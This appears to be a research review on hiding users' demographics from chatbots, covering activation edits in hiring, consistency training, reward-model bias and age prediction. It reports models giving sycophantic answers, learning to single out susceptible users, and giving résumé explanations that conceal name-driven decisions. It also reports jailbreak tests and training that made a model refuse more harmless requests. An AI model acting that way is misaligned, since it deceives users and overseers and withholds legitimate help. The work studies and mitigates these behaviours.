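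These readings may overstate how firmly the models held such beliefs. In neutral conversations, the probes for Gemma and Llama drifted towards classifying users as children, which suggests that the probes become less reliable as conversations get longer. The models' answers are firmer evidence. When Gemma's users asked for advice or creative writing where their gender was relevant, stereotypes that conflicted with their stated gender raised mentions of the wrong gender by 8 to 26 percentage points. The other two models showed no consistent increase.

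Neplenbroek and colleagues then steered the models towards the stated group by adding a multiple of a probe's weights to the activations, as in the dashboard study. At the end of the conversation, all three models treated the stated group as the most likely one in more than 77% of conversations, and in every conversation for many groups. The models also mentioned that group more often in their answers. When the researchers steered too hard, the answers deteriorated until they consisted only of the group's name.

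Steering towards "no information" would have come closest to blinding, but it mostly failed. For some attributes, it lowered the stereotyped group's probability in the model's internal predictions. Yet the models mentioned that group more often than before when users asked questions to which their attributes were relevant. This may be because the probe learned "no information" from short greetings, so adding that direction makes a conversation look more like a greeting without removing the clues already in it.

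If the baker says she is a woman and then asks about welding an oven door, steering could stop the model from treating her as a man. It would do so by making the model more certain that she is a woman, which is the opposite of blinding.

### Hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks used affine editing to remove race and gender from hiring decisions. Their work followed Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, who studied two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B. That edit, according to Karvonen and Marks, halved racial bias but transferred poorly to differently worded prompts. They therefore found their directions in one kind of text and tested them on another:

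1. They gave the model short invented scenarios, such as hiring and credit decisions, in which names, pronouns or explicit statements signalled race and gender. At each layer, they averaged the activations over all positions in the text for each group.
2. They subtracted one group's average from the other's and divided each number by its usual spread. After scaling the result to length 1, they had a direction u for each attribute.
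3. They calculated b, the midpoint between the two groups along u.
4. As the model read real résumés, they replaced each list of activations v with v − Σ(v · u − b)u, where the sum covers the race and gender directions. They did this at every position and every layer.

Averaging over all positions avoids having to find the words that carry an applicant's race. Unlike LEACE, this procedure doesn't guarantee that a linear classifier will fail on new texts, because the averages and midpoints come from the invented scenarios.

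The edit nevertheless worked in all four open models tested. Before the edit, Mistral Small 24B favoured Black applicants by 2% in a simple scenario and by 11% once the prompt included details about the company Meta, despite the anti-bias instructions. Afterwards, the gaps between groups across models and scenarios were typically below 1% and never above 2.5%. The edit also reduced the bias from college affiliations, such as membership in Howard University's alumni network, so names and college affiliations seem to influence the model partly through the same internal direction.

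The models' written explanations did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when Karvonen and Marks changed only the name and pronouns, and none of the explanations they asked it for mentioned race or gender. It accepted one résumé under the name Tamika Williams for its "strong technical fundamentals" but rejected it under the name Todd Baker, partly for an "outdated resume format".

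To measure side effects, Karvonen and Marks tested the edited models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and recorded how many applicants the models accepted in a realistic scenario.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Applicants accepted before | Applicants accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
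| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

After ablation, the Gemma-3 models stopped giving valid answers, possibly because their activations are unusually large. With affine editing they still gave valid answers, but Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7 points on the exam.

Gemma-3 12B also accepted 13.5 percentage points more applicants after the edit. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to correcting bias, but this is doubtful here. If one group's acceptance rate is 12 points below the other's, raising it to match lifts the average of the two by only 6 points. The edit probably made the model more lenient towards everyone. In simple scenarios, where the models had shown little bias, acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points.

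The tests covered only Black and white applicants and only men and women. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026), an audit of 29 models, found that models penalized disabled candidates while favouring female and Black ones. Removing race and gender information would not reduce the penalty for disabled candidates.

### Larger models and other tasks

*CogBias* (2026) reduced biased behaviour in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B by subtracting bias directions from their activations, so this kind of edit can work in models more than twice the size of those in the hiring study. The evidence is less direct, though, because the paper targeted cognitive biases, such as errors of judgement, and its probes were least accurate for social biases.

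The bias can also change with model size. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications each. Llama-3.1-8B favoured applicants with Black-sounding names by 3 percentage points, while Llama-3.3-70B showed no significant racial gap but favoured women. Developers would therefore need to measure the bias and fit the edit separately for each model.

*Fair on the Surface?* (2026) removed a gender direction from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B while they recommended books or films. The models' activations became less sensitive to gender, as intended, but their recommendations for the different gender conditions moved further apart. The study suggests that the edit destabilized the recommendations instead of making them neutral. The edit changed only five layers, whereas Karvonen and Marks changed them all, so the remaining layers may also have reintroduced the difference.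 Checking such an edit therefore requires comparing the model's answers as well as its activations.

### Persuasion and general ability

None of these studies measured persuasion. The hiring study provides the best evidence on general ability: scores on a multiple-choice exam fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. An exam doesn't show whether an edited chatbot can still follow a long conversation or explain a loan clearly.

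It is also unclear whether erasing directions found in descriptions of job applicants would remove the same information about the user. A model might represent "this applicant is a woman" and "my user is a woman" differently. If so, a lender that reused the hiring directions might barely change how its chatbot represents the baker.

Even a successful edit might make little difference to a sales pitch, because the chatbot could still read that a bank turned the baker down and exploit her worry about it. The edit would also apply to every request, so it could hide her age from the chatbot when she asks about ibuprofen.

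A direct test could have an open model argue for a position with many people and neutralize the model's demographic directions in a random half of the conversations. It would need a large sample, because personal information added little in the UK persuasion experiments. It would also need a third group in which researchers remove random directions, as Belrose and colleagues did with parts of speech. Without that control, researchers couldn't tell whether the model became less persuasive because it lost demographic information or because it got worse at writing.

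## Training the model to answer everyone alike

Consistency training, the fourth blinding technique, changes the model before anyone uses it, whereas an edit to the activations has to run every time the model reads a message. Developers show the model a request with a cue and the same request without it, or with the opposite cue, and penalize any difference between the two answers. After enough pairs like "I'm a woman who runs a bakery" and "I'm a man who runs a bakery", the model should give both owners the same advice about a loan. It may still recognize that one of them is a woman, as long as this doesn't change its answer.

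### Copying the answer to a clean prompt

Researchers first used consistency training against sycophancy, so the cues were users' opinions. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions. Both pair a clean prompt, such as "What is 2+2? (A): 5, (B): 4", with a wrapped prompt that adds a cue, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?"

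In the output version, which Chua and colleagues had introduced earlier, the model answers the clean prompt, and developers then fine-tune it to give the same answer to the wrapped prompt. The activation version ignores the answer and trains the model to process both prompts alike. It minimizes the average, over layers and positions in the text, of

‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²

where h is the list of activations for the wrapped prompt and h₀ is the list that the model computed for the clean prompt before training began. The average covers only the ending that the two prompts share, because training on every position proved unstable. If the baker opens with "I'm a woman", the shared ending includes her whole question. If she adds it after the question, the shared ending includes almost nothing.

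Irpan and colleagues copied the clean activations into Gemma 2 2B while it read wrapped prompts, to estimate the most the activation version could achieve. The model then resisted users' wrong suggestions 86% of the time, up from 49%. When it was trained instead, it resisted them 64% of the time.

They also trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, once to resist wrong suggestions and once to resist jailbreaks, which wrap harmful requests in something like a role-playing story to trick a model into fulfilling them.

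| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Before training | Output version | Activation version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resists the user's wrong suggestion | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
| Answers exam questions correctly without a suggestion | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |
| Fulfils jailbroken harmful requests (ClearHarm) | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Fulfils jailbroken harmful requests (WildguardTest) | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% |
| Answers harmless requests that look harmful (XSTest) | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
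| Answers harmless requests that look harmful (WildJailbreak) | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

Gemini already resisted most wrong suggestions, so it had little room to improve, and the activation version's gain was within the margin of error. Gemma 3 27B started lower, at 67.8%, and rose to about 80% with either version. The output version almost eliminated successful jailbreaks on one test but also made Gemini refuse many more harmless requests. There were only 191 of these requests, chosen to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would probably notice a smaller change.

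In Gemma 3 4B, output training made the answers to clean and wrapped prompts more alike but moved the activations for those prompts further apart. A probe might therefore still detect a cue that no longer affects what the model writes.

Preference training instead uses such pairs to make one reply to a prompt more likely and another less likely. When Irpan and colleagues made the clean answer the preferred reply, Gemma 2 2B resisted wrong suggestions better than with any other method, but Gemini's resistance fell from 86% to 73%. *Mitigating LLM Biases Toward Spurious Social Contexts Using Direct Preference Optimization* (Nam and Demszky, 2026) applies preference training to irrelevant social details. According to *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026), Nam and Demszky's method favours the reasoning the model produced when the prompt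 left those details out.

All of these methods depend on the model answering the clean prompt well. This is doubtful for user attributes, because Panda and colleagues found that most models guess that an undescribed user is male, white and well-off. Copying the clean answer could therefore give the baker advice written for a well-off man.

### Why identical answers get different scores

Demir and colleagues, most of them at Meta, compare groups with each other instead of with a clean prompt. They built 2,582 counterfactual pairs from public collections of health questions, general requests and facts about well-known people. In 1,636 pairs the race varies (Black or white), and in 946 the gender varies (female or male). One language model wrote the pairs, and another sorted them using a policy the researchers developed with domain experts.

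| Label | Pairs | Desired behaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Same advice, depth and tone | Cooking instructions |
| Dependent | 379 | Use the attribute | Notable female or male filmmakers |
| Agnostic | 466 | Either is acceptable | Advice before a blind date |

They then tested Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with 8 billion parameters. A chat model wrote 16 replies to each prompt in the invariant pairs. They kept only replies without racial or gendered words and scored each one under both prompts in the pair. Since the reply was the same, any difference in score came from the prompt.

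| Prompts compared | Average extra score under the white or male prompt | Comparisons in which that prompt scored higher | Extra score if the reply was written for the white or male user | Extra score if it was written for the Black or female user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black | 0.24 | 69% | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Male and female | 0.24 | 74% | 0.38 | 0.09 |

The reward model scored replies about 0.24 higher under white and male prompts, regardless of which prompt they were written for. It also scored replies higher under the prompt they were written for, by about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender, so it rewarded some tailoring even in replies that never mentioned race or gender. These scores have no fixed unit, so their size is a poor measure of how noticeable the tailoring would be to a user.

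The flat bonus can arise because a reward model learns only to compare replies to the same prompt. Its training minimizes

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where r is the score, x is the prompt, y⁺ is the reply people preferred and y⁻ is the one they rejected. Suppose the preferred and rejected replies score 5 and 3 under the woman's prompt, and 7 and 5 under the man's. The difference is 2 in both cases, so nothing in the training discourages the higher scores for the man.

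The preference for tailoring may come from the people who judged the replies. In *From Constitutions to Control*, ordinary reward models trained on gender-biased judgements reproduced most of the bias. A reward model that added up weighted scores on separate criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving overly harsh feedback, reproduced much less of it. This model could learn only how much weight to give each criterion, which left it fewer ways to reward gender differences. Developers could also inspect the weights and change them. In a separate experiment, the researchers found that the fitted weights rewarded sycophancy, changed them to penalize it, and trained models that were much less sensitive to users' opinions.

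### How reinforcement learning widens the gap

In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, a reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Demir and colleagues used a common method called GRPO, which generates 16 replies to a prompt and standardizes their scores:

zᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

Here rᵢ is one reply's score, and r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 replies' scores. A flat bonus cancels out because it raises rᵢ and r̄ equally, but the preference for tailoring doesn't. If a warm reply scores above average under the woman's prompt and a direct list scores above average under the man's, GRPO trains the model to send her the warm reply and him the list.

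Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 10,000 prompts from conversations that never refer to people. The resulting model treated the groups almost alike but wasn't very helpful. After 1,000 steps of GRPO on the invariant pairs, it was more helpful but less even-handed. Before GRPO, the reward model scored replies written for one group about the same as replies written for the other, once the demographic words had been swapped. After GRPO, it gave clearly higher scores to each group's own replies under that group's prompt.

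When a user asked how to help a white grandmother find a Medicare plan, the trained model gave general guidance. For a Black grandmother, it said the task required "culturally competent, patient-centered support" and recommended special programmes. Demir and colleagues counted this as a failure because they treated choosing a Medicare plan as an invariant request, though some readers may find part of the extra advice useful.

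The starting model is more even-handed than a real chatbot would be before reinforcement learning, because its fine-tuning data left out people altogether. But the mechanism needs only a reward model that scores tailored replies higher. In 2024 experiments by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, models similarly learned to single out susceptible users because tailoring replies to them earned approval.

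### Four ways to penalize the difference

Demir and colleagues tested four additions to GRPO, all on invariant pairs.

Response Matching penalizes differences between the model's next-word probabilities under the two prompts, given the same preceding text. It also penalizes harmless differences, such as "she" instead of "he".

Reward Symmetrization scores each reply under both the woman's prompt and the man's, and uses the average as the reward. Before a reply to the woman is scored under the man's prompt, a set of rules called τ swaps its demographic words, so "She can call tomorrow" becomes "He can call tomorrow". Averaging lowers the reward for a reply that scores well only under its own prompt, but a reply with uneven scores can still win. One that scores 10 and 2 averages 6, which beats one that scores 5 under both.

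Reward Expectation Matching compares whole groups of replies. If x is the woman's prompt and x′ is the man's, it minimizes

L = ½(μ − μ′)²

where μ is the average score of replies to x, scored under x, and μ′ is the average score of replies to x′, scored under x′. GRPO needs a reward for each reply, so the researchers derived one from this loss. A reply to the woman receives

zᵢ − α(r̄₋ᵢ − r̄′)(rᵢ − r̄₋ᵢ)

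where r̄₋ᵢ is the average score of the other replies to her, r̄′ is the average for replies to him, and α, set to 0.1, controls the strength of the correction.

Suppose the other replies to her average 4 and the other replies to him average 5. A reply to her that scores 6 gains 0.1 × 1 × 2 = 0.2 in extra reward. By the matching formula for the man's prompt, a reply to him that scores 7 loses 0.2. This extra term makes better replies to her more likely and better replies to him less likely. Making his answers worse would lower L just as well as improving hers. The ordinary reward zᵢ limits this because it is still higher for better replies to him.

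This objective compares scores from different prompts, so a flat bonus for men could look like better answers for men. Transformed Reward Expectation Matching avoids this by comparing both sets of replies under the same prompt:

L = ½(E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½(E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²

y is a reply to the woman, y′ is a reply to the man, and E is the average. The first term scores both sets of replies as if they were for her, and the second scores them as if they were for him. The table shows two invented cases where the untransformed objective goes wrong.

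| | Same answers, but the reward model adds 1 under the man's prompt | Different answers, each favoured under its own prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Her replies, scored under her prompt | 4 | 4 |
| His replies after swapping words, scored under her prompt | 4 | 3 |
| His replies, scored under his prompt | 5 | 4 |
| Her replies after swapping words, scored under his prompt | 5 | 3 |
| Loss in Reward Expectation Matching | 0.5 | 0 |
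| Loss in the transformed version | 0 | 1 |

In the first case, the simpler objective penalizes a model that treats both users identically, and in the second it misses a real difference. The transformed version handles both cases correctly, but like the simpler one, it compares only average scores. If a reassuring reply and a detailed one score equally well under both prompts, the model can keep reassuring her and giving him details without penalty.

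The rules in τ also change only explicit words such as "woman", "he" and "Black", leaving first names and other indirect cues as they are. They apply regardless of whom a word describes, so they might change the business partner's gender along with the baker's.

### What the objectives achieved

All four objectives slowed the growth of group differences but did not stop it. In DiscrimEval, a model answers yes or no to decisions such as whether to approve a loan, and researchers compare its log-odds of "yes" across groups. Ordinary GRPO ended with the largest gap, but the gap under Reward Expectation Matching was still far larger than the starting model's. Every method produced similar general answer quality, which the reward model scored on prompts that mention no people.

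To assess longer answers, three language models rated each reply on whether its substance, tone and assumptions about the user's abilities would stay the same for the other group, and on whether it made unrequested comments about race or gender. The transformed objective received the highest ratings on all four criteria and ordinary GRPO the lowest. The judges rated each reply without seeing its counterpart, and their agreement was only fair after correcting for chance (average weighted kappa of 0.26 to 0.39). Averaging over many pairs reduces this noise but wouldn't remove a bias that the judges share.

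Response Matching did well on forced-choice tests, in which the model picks an option, but much worse on open-ended answers, because small differences in next-word probabilities accumulate over a long reply. If two versions agreed on each word 99% of the time, a 300-word answer would match throughout only about 5% of the time. In one example, a model trained with Response Matching gave a white user and a Black user similar opening advice on saving money, then added Black-led institutions and unsourced statistics about Black savers to the Black user's reply. Another forced-choice test, BBQ, showed little difference between ordinary GRPO and the four objectives, so a developer who relied on it would have missed the problem with open-ended answers.

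Reward Symmetrization reduced stereotypes but added whole paragraphs about demographics. When a man and a woman asked about fixed-rate and variable-rate mortgages, the model gave the man a neutral comparison but told the woman that women often prefer fixed rates and that these were safer for them because of lower average incomes and career interruptions. This reply would steer her towards one product because of her gender. The transformed objective's remaining failures were mostly unnecessary remarks, such as saying that a female chef's training is the same for "any gender".

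Doubling the correction strength α to 0.2 narrowed the DiscrimEval gap further, but it also lowered answer quality and the judges' ratings.

### When the cue is right

Developers can label pairs in advance, but consistency training usually treats every cue as something to ignore. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested how this affects models' use of correct cues. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with four methods, each on the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions with hints such as "I believe the answer is B". Two methods were Irpan's output and activation versions of consistency training. The third matched the models' attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on earlier words. The fourth used reinforcement learning to make the model choose the hinted option about as often with the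 hint as without it.

The table shows how often a wrong hint changed an answer that the model would otherwise have got right. The hint types the model wasn't trained on include a misleading fact and a wrong answer planted earlier in the conversation.

| Model and hint type | Before training | Output | Activation | Attention | Answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, trained hint | 49.0% | 11.6% | 24.1% | 25.7% | 9.1% |
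| Gemma, five untrained types | 54.6% | 42.1% | 47.9% | 48.6% | 28.2% |
| Llama, trained hint | 55.5% | 35.0% | 23.6% | 27.4% | 4.2% |
| Llama, five untrained types | 42.1% | 42.1% | 32.6% | 34.8% | 18.8% |

Every method made the models more resistant to the type of hint used in training, with a smaller effect on other types. Gemma's low figures with the answer-rate method are partly misleading, because that model chose option D on 54% of questions without any hint, which makes it look resistant to hints for other letters.

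Training reduced the influence of correct hints about as much as that of wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues took questions that the models got wrong without hints and added a hint at either the right answer or another wrong one. Before training, each kind of hint swayed the models on more than half of these questions. Depending on the training method, the drop in influence ranged from 2 percentage points smaller for correct hints than for wrong ones to 7 points larger.

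The training objective explains why, since the model can satisfy it completely by ignoring the hint, and 80% of the hints in training were wrong. The output version's target was the model's own answer without the hint. When the hint was right, this target still contradicted it on 144 of 239 questions for Gemma and 114 for Llama. Gupta and colleagues tried replacing these wrong targets with the correct answer, but this mostly weakened the training's effect on both correct and wrong hints.

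The effect of training also depended on where the hint appeared. Every training hint came before the question. When Gupta and colleagues moved the hint to the end of the prompt, the activation and attention methods removed less than a tenth of the errors that wrong hints caused. The answer-rate method on Llama depended much less on position. Varying the hint's position during output training made the training work for hints at the end too, but for Llama it halved the effect on hints at the start.

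Finally, they examined the few attention heads, components that move information from one part of a text to another, that carry a hint to the answer. Most of the errors that remained after consistency training still passed through these heads. Replacing the heads' activations with their values from the same prompt without the hint corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, while doing the same to randomly chosen heads corrected at most 12%. The activation and attention methods seemed to work mainly by changing earlier layers, which left the heads able to carry any hint that still reached them. Hints also gained influence after further harmless fine-tuning, though this happened in models without consistency training too.

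On Gemma, fine-tuning on the model's own answers without any hints achieved two thirds of the output version's reduction on the trained hint, so some of the benefit didn't come from comparing prompts. Consistency training can also make a model worse if the clean answers are bad. Gupta and colleagues cite Africa and Mani's *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), which found that it made already sycophantic models more sycophantic.

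### From hints to user attributes

The four-method comparison used only cues about the answer, such as "I believe the answer is B." Its findings about position and attention heads may not apply to cues about age or gender, such as "I'm 58," because different attention heads may carry those cues.

The loss of useful cues is more likely to carry over, because it follows from the objective. If developers train a model only on pairs in which age doesn't matter, the model can avoid every penalty by ignoring age. It might then overlook the baker's age when she asks about ibuprofen. Demir and colleagues tried to prevent this by mixing in dependent pairs, for which they used the ordinary reward. On those pairs, the judges rated replies from the model trained with the transformed objective about as highly as the starting model's, but they gave lower ratings to the model trained with ordinary GRPO.

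With mixed training, however, the model answered fewer multiple-choice questions correctly under the transformed objective than under ordinary GRPO when the groups did call for different treatment. Its DiscrimEval gap grew equally under both. The model therefore learned some of the distinction between relevant and irrelevant attributes, but not enough to keep all the benefits of either kind of training.

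Another option is to reward correct answers directly. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026), Wang, Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning with hints that were right half the time, and rewarded the model for answering correctly whether or not the hint was right. According to Gupta and colleagues, these models still performed well when the hint was right. Rewarding correct answers is harder with user attributes, because few loan questions have a single correct answer.

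The effect of position is worth testing for user attributes too, since the baker's gender could appear in a profile, in her first sentence or in her signature. A developer who trains the model to ignore gender in one of these places can't assume that it will also do so in the others.

### What equal answers do to persuasion

None of these studies measured whether people changed their minds. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) came closest. It trained models to keep their language, framing and persuasion symmetric across paired political prompts.

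One method combines a reward for keeping the same tone across a pair of prompts with a reward for answering both equally helpfully. A model trained only on tone can earn the reward by hedging, refusing or presenting both sides of every question without answering it. If it is trained only on helpfulness, it learns to argue for whatever position it is asked to, but subtler differences in wording remain. Training on both rewards in a single run is meant to prevent both problems.

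A consistency penalty limits how differently a model treats people, but not how much it pressures them. The lender's chatbot could warn every customer about Friday's rate rise without triggering the penalty. A pitch aimed only at older customers would trigger it if the training pairs varied age, but Demir and colleagues' pairs vary only race and gender.

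## What is lost in helpfulness and accessibility

All four blinding techniques can reduce a chatbot's helpfulness along with its sales pressure, because the facts that help it sell to the baker can also help it advise her. How much help she loses depends on what she asks.

Some answers are just as helpful when the model is blinded to user attributes. If a user asks how much water to add to 10 kg of flour for a dough with 65% hydration (water weighing 65% as much as the flour), the answer is 6.5 kg whoever the user is.

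Blinding a chatbot to a user's age makes its answers to some questions vaguer. Suppose a 58-year-old user asks how much she must save each year to have $90,000 when she turns 67. A chatbot that knows her age can tell her $10,000, ignoring interest. A blinded one can only tell her to divide $90,000 by the number of years until she turns 67, or list the results for several ages. Both replies are correct, but the blinded one leaves some of the work to her.

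Blinding can also make an answer unsafe. Suppose the baker takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and told her assistant so last month. She now opens a chat that uses no memories and asks how much ibuprofen she can take for her back. The usual over-the-counter limit for adults is 1,200 mg a day, but combining ibuprofen with warfarin raises her risk of serious bleeding, so a reply that gives only the usual limit could injure her. A more careful reply would include a warning for people on blood thinners, but that helps only if she reads it and knows that warfarin is one.

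The harm from blinding depends partly on how the model handles the missing fact. It can explain how the answer varies, ask a question, or assume a typical user, and only the last of these hides the problem from the user.

### How much background improves answers

*Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured the value of background information about the user with a test called PENGUIN. It has 14,000 scenarios about health, money, relationships and four other areas, half from Reddit posts and half invented with GPT-4o's help. Each pairs a question, such as whether to leave a partner of five years, with a ten-field profile of the person asking, which includes age, gender, finances, mental health, history of self-harm and current emotion.

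Six models answered each question with and without the profile. GPT-4o, which saw the full profile both times, then scored every reply from 1 to 5 on sensitivity to risk, empathy and fit to the person. The average score rose 43%, from 2.79 without the profile to 4.00 with it.

Part of this gain follows from how Wu and colleagues define safety. A third of the score measures how well a response fits the user, and a model that knows nothing about the user can hardly do well on that. GPT-4o's scores agreed well with human annotators' scores on 350 sampled cases, so using it as the judge seems a smaller concern. Four of the six models tested were open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and current frontier models may handle missing background better.

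Some facts helped much more than others. When the researchers gave the models one field at a time, emotion, mental health and self-harm history raised the scores most. So a model blinded only to gender would probably lose little on this test. But a manipulator would also most like to know a person's emotional state and mental health.

A fixed list of permitted attributes may not resolve this conflict. In 50 scenarios, Wu and colleagues gave models only three user attributes. Always supplying emotion, mental health and self-harm history produced moderate scores, while choosing the best three for each scenario produced higher ones. They found the best three by trying all 120 combinations and keeping the highest score. This somewhat exaggerates the advantage, because some combinations score highest partly by chance.

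*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) found a similar gap in eight models that read images as well as text. When the models lacked the user's background, their replies scored about 1 to 1.5, near the bottom of the scale, on tailoring and on connecting the danger in a picture to the user's situation. The models gave stock advice such as "consult a professional". None reliably inferred a hidden vulnerability from the picture and conversation alone.

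This last result weakens one argument against blinding. If models seldom notice that a user is vulnerable unless told, stopping them from guessing removes little protection. Most of the loss would come from hiding information that users have stated.

Tests that don't consider who the user is can miss this loss. In *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025), GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered health and finance questions that contained no personal details. OpenAI's o3 then rated the safety of each reply from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a specific person. Professionals with experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote the profiles of these people, who ranged from low to high vulnerability.

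The replies scored about 5 ("safe") for a generic user and 5 to 6 for people with low vulnerability. For people with medium vulnerability, the finance replies still scored about 5, but the health replies dropped to 4. For highly vulnerable people, such as someone with a chronic illness, heavy debt and little support, the same replies scored 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). A developer who tested a blinded chatbot only on generic users would conclude that it was safe for everyone.

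Kempermann and colleagues didn't check o3's ratings against experts' ratings, and a judge that reads a list of someone's problems may find more risks regardless of the reply. The exact size of the drop is therefore uncertain, though a drop appeared in all three models and both subjects.

A model that is given a user's background may not use it well. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) tested models that had the user's profile and judged most of them still too unsafe for real use, even when prompted to reason step by step. Blinding a model to a user's background deprives the user only of the help the model would actually have given by using it.

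Background information about a user can also make answers less safe. Guo and colleagues found that harmless notes made dangerous requests look legitimate, which they attribute to models inferring the user's intent from the notes instead of the request. A blinded model should be safer in such cases.

### Accessibility

A correct answer may still be of no use to someone who can't read or follow it. Accessibility needs mostly concern the form of a reply, and they vary widely:

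- Someone who left school early may prefer "paying the loan back in monthly steps" to "amortization".
- A blind person may use a screen reader, software that speaks the text aloud. It can turn a wide table into a long run of numbers, and a diagram drawn with keyboard symbols into a string of punctuation.
- Someone reading in a second language may stumble over idioms such as "ballpark figure".
- A person with a cognitive disability may want one step at a time, with a reminder of which steps are finished.
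- An older person may want larger text, which the app controls and the model doesn't, or may need no change at all.

A chatbot can learn of an accessibility need when the user states it or when the model guesses it, and stated needs are more reliable. A blind person's typed question may not show that they use a screen reader, so a model would rarely guess it. Spelling mistakes are easier to notice but easy to misread, since a lawyer with dyslexia may make many and still want full legal detail. If a model guesses that someone is 75 and simplifies its answer, it may leave out information that the person wanted.

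Models adapt their style to the other speaker without being asked. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had 16 Gemma and Llama models take over one speaker's lines in existing English dialogues. The dialogues came from film scripts, radio interviews and conversations written by English learners. The researchers compared the other speaker's previous line with each generated line, the original human reply and a line drawn at random.

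For length, they scored the match as

1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

where a and b are the lengths of the two lines. If the user writes 10 words and the model writes 30, the score is 1 − 20/40 = 0.5, and equal lengths score 1. With 16 models and three sets of dialogues, there were 48 comparisons. The models matched length better than random lines did in 39 of them, and better than the human replies did in 30. In 38, the models also reused more of the other speaker's words than people had.

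A user who writes short, plain sentences may therefore get shorter, plainer replies without asking. This could help a second-language speaker, although the study measured resemblance, not whether anyone understood the replies better. Matching can also produce replies of the wrong length, since someone who dictates long messages because typing is painful may want short replies. The effect may also be weaker in real chatbots, because the instruction-trained versions of the models generally adapted less than the versions without that training. The exception was proper nouns, which the instruction-trained versions repeated more often than people did.

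The four blinding techniques would probably affect stated and guessed needs differently, as this table sets out by reasoning from how each one works.

| Technique | "Short sentences, please" | "I have dyslexia" | A need guessed from writing style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing personal details | Stays | May disappear if the tool treats it as a health detail | Stays unless the tool also rewrites the style |
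| Limiting memory | Lasts until the session ends | Lasts until the session ends | Lasts until the session ends |
| Erasing demographic information | Should stay | Fades if the edit covers disability | Fades if the style correlates with an erased attribute |
| Training for equal answers | Stays if training preserves such requests | Fades if the training pairs vary disability | Fades if the training pairs vary style |

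A particular weakness of rewriting is that it can remove details that could help the chatbot choose its words. The baker's years of schooling don't change the terms of a loan, so they would probably fail the relevance test in Zhang and colleagues' pipeline. Restoring her identity in the pipeline's optional final step could recover some of that benefit.

Developers who train a model to give equal answers must decide what "equal" means. Demir and colleagues' rule requires equal advice, depth and tone across race and gender. Extending it to education or disability would train the model to give everyone an equally difficult explanation. Requiring the same facts but allowing different wording would avoid this, though the training would then have to distinguish a simpler explanation from a condescending or incomplete one.

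### Estimating age to protect minors

Age is a harder case because the service may need to know it even when the user would rather hide it. In January 2026, ChatGPT began predicting which accounts belong to people under 18 (Panzer, *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*, 2026). YouTube runs a similar system, according to Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s*.

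OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* lists account age, the times of day when someone is active, usage patterns and stated age as signals for predicting a user's age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics a user discusses. The system can override the date of birth given at sign-up, so a teenager who claims to be 25 may still receive the teen protections.

These protections reduce exposure to graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, content that promotes unhealthy dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. OpenAI also shows no advertisements in these accounts. Guessing a user's age therefore reduces teenagers' exposure to advertising, and blinding the service to age would remove that protection.

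OpenAI's age-estimation system can mistake adults for minors and minors for adults. Sherwood News, citing a Wall Street Journal report, wrote that the system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. That error rate mattered because OpenAI was planning an adult mode, which it later delayed. The system may have improved since.

ChatGPT applies its teen protections when a user's age is uncertain, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's New Age Radar*. This protects more minors but also restricts more adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were placed in the teen version and had to supply more personal information to leave it. Adults can prove their age to Persona, an outside verification company, with a live selfie or a government ID. OpenAI's help page acknowledges that the prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rate for adults.

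A service with mostly adult users needs a low error rate for adults, because even a rate of 5% could affect many people. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 accounts belong to minors, and the system misses 12% of them and wrongly flags 5% of adults. It would place 88 minors and 45 adults in the teen version, so about a third of the people there would be adults. The 5% and the share of minors are invented for illustration.

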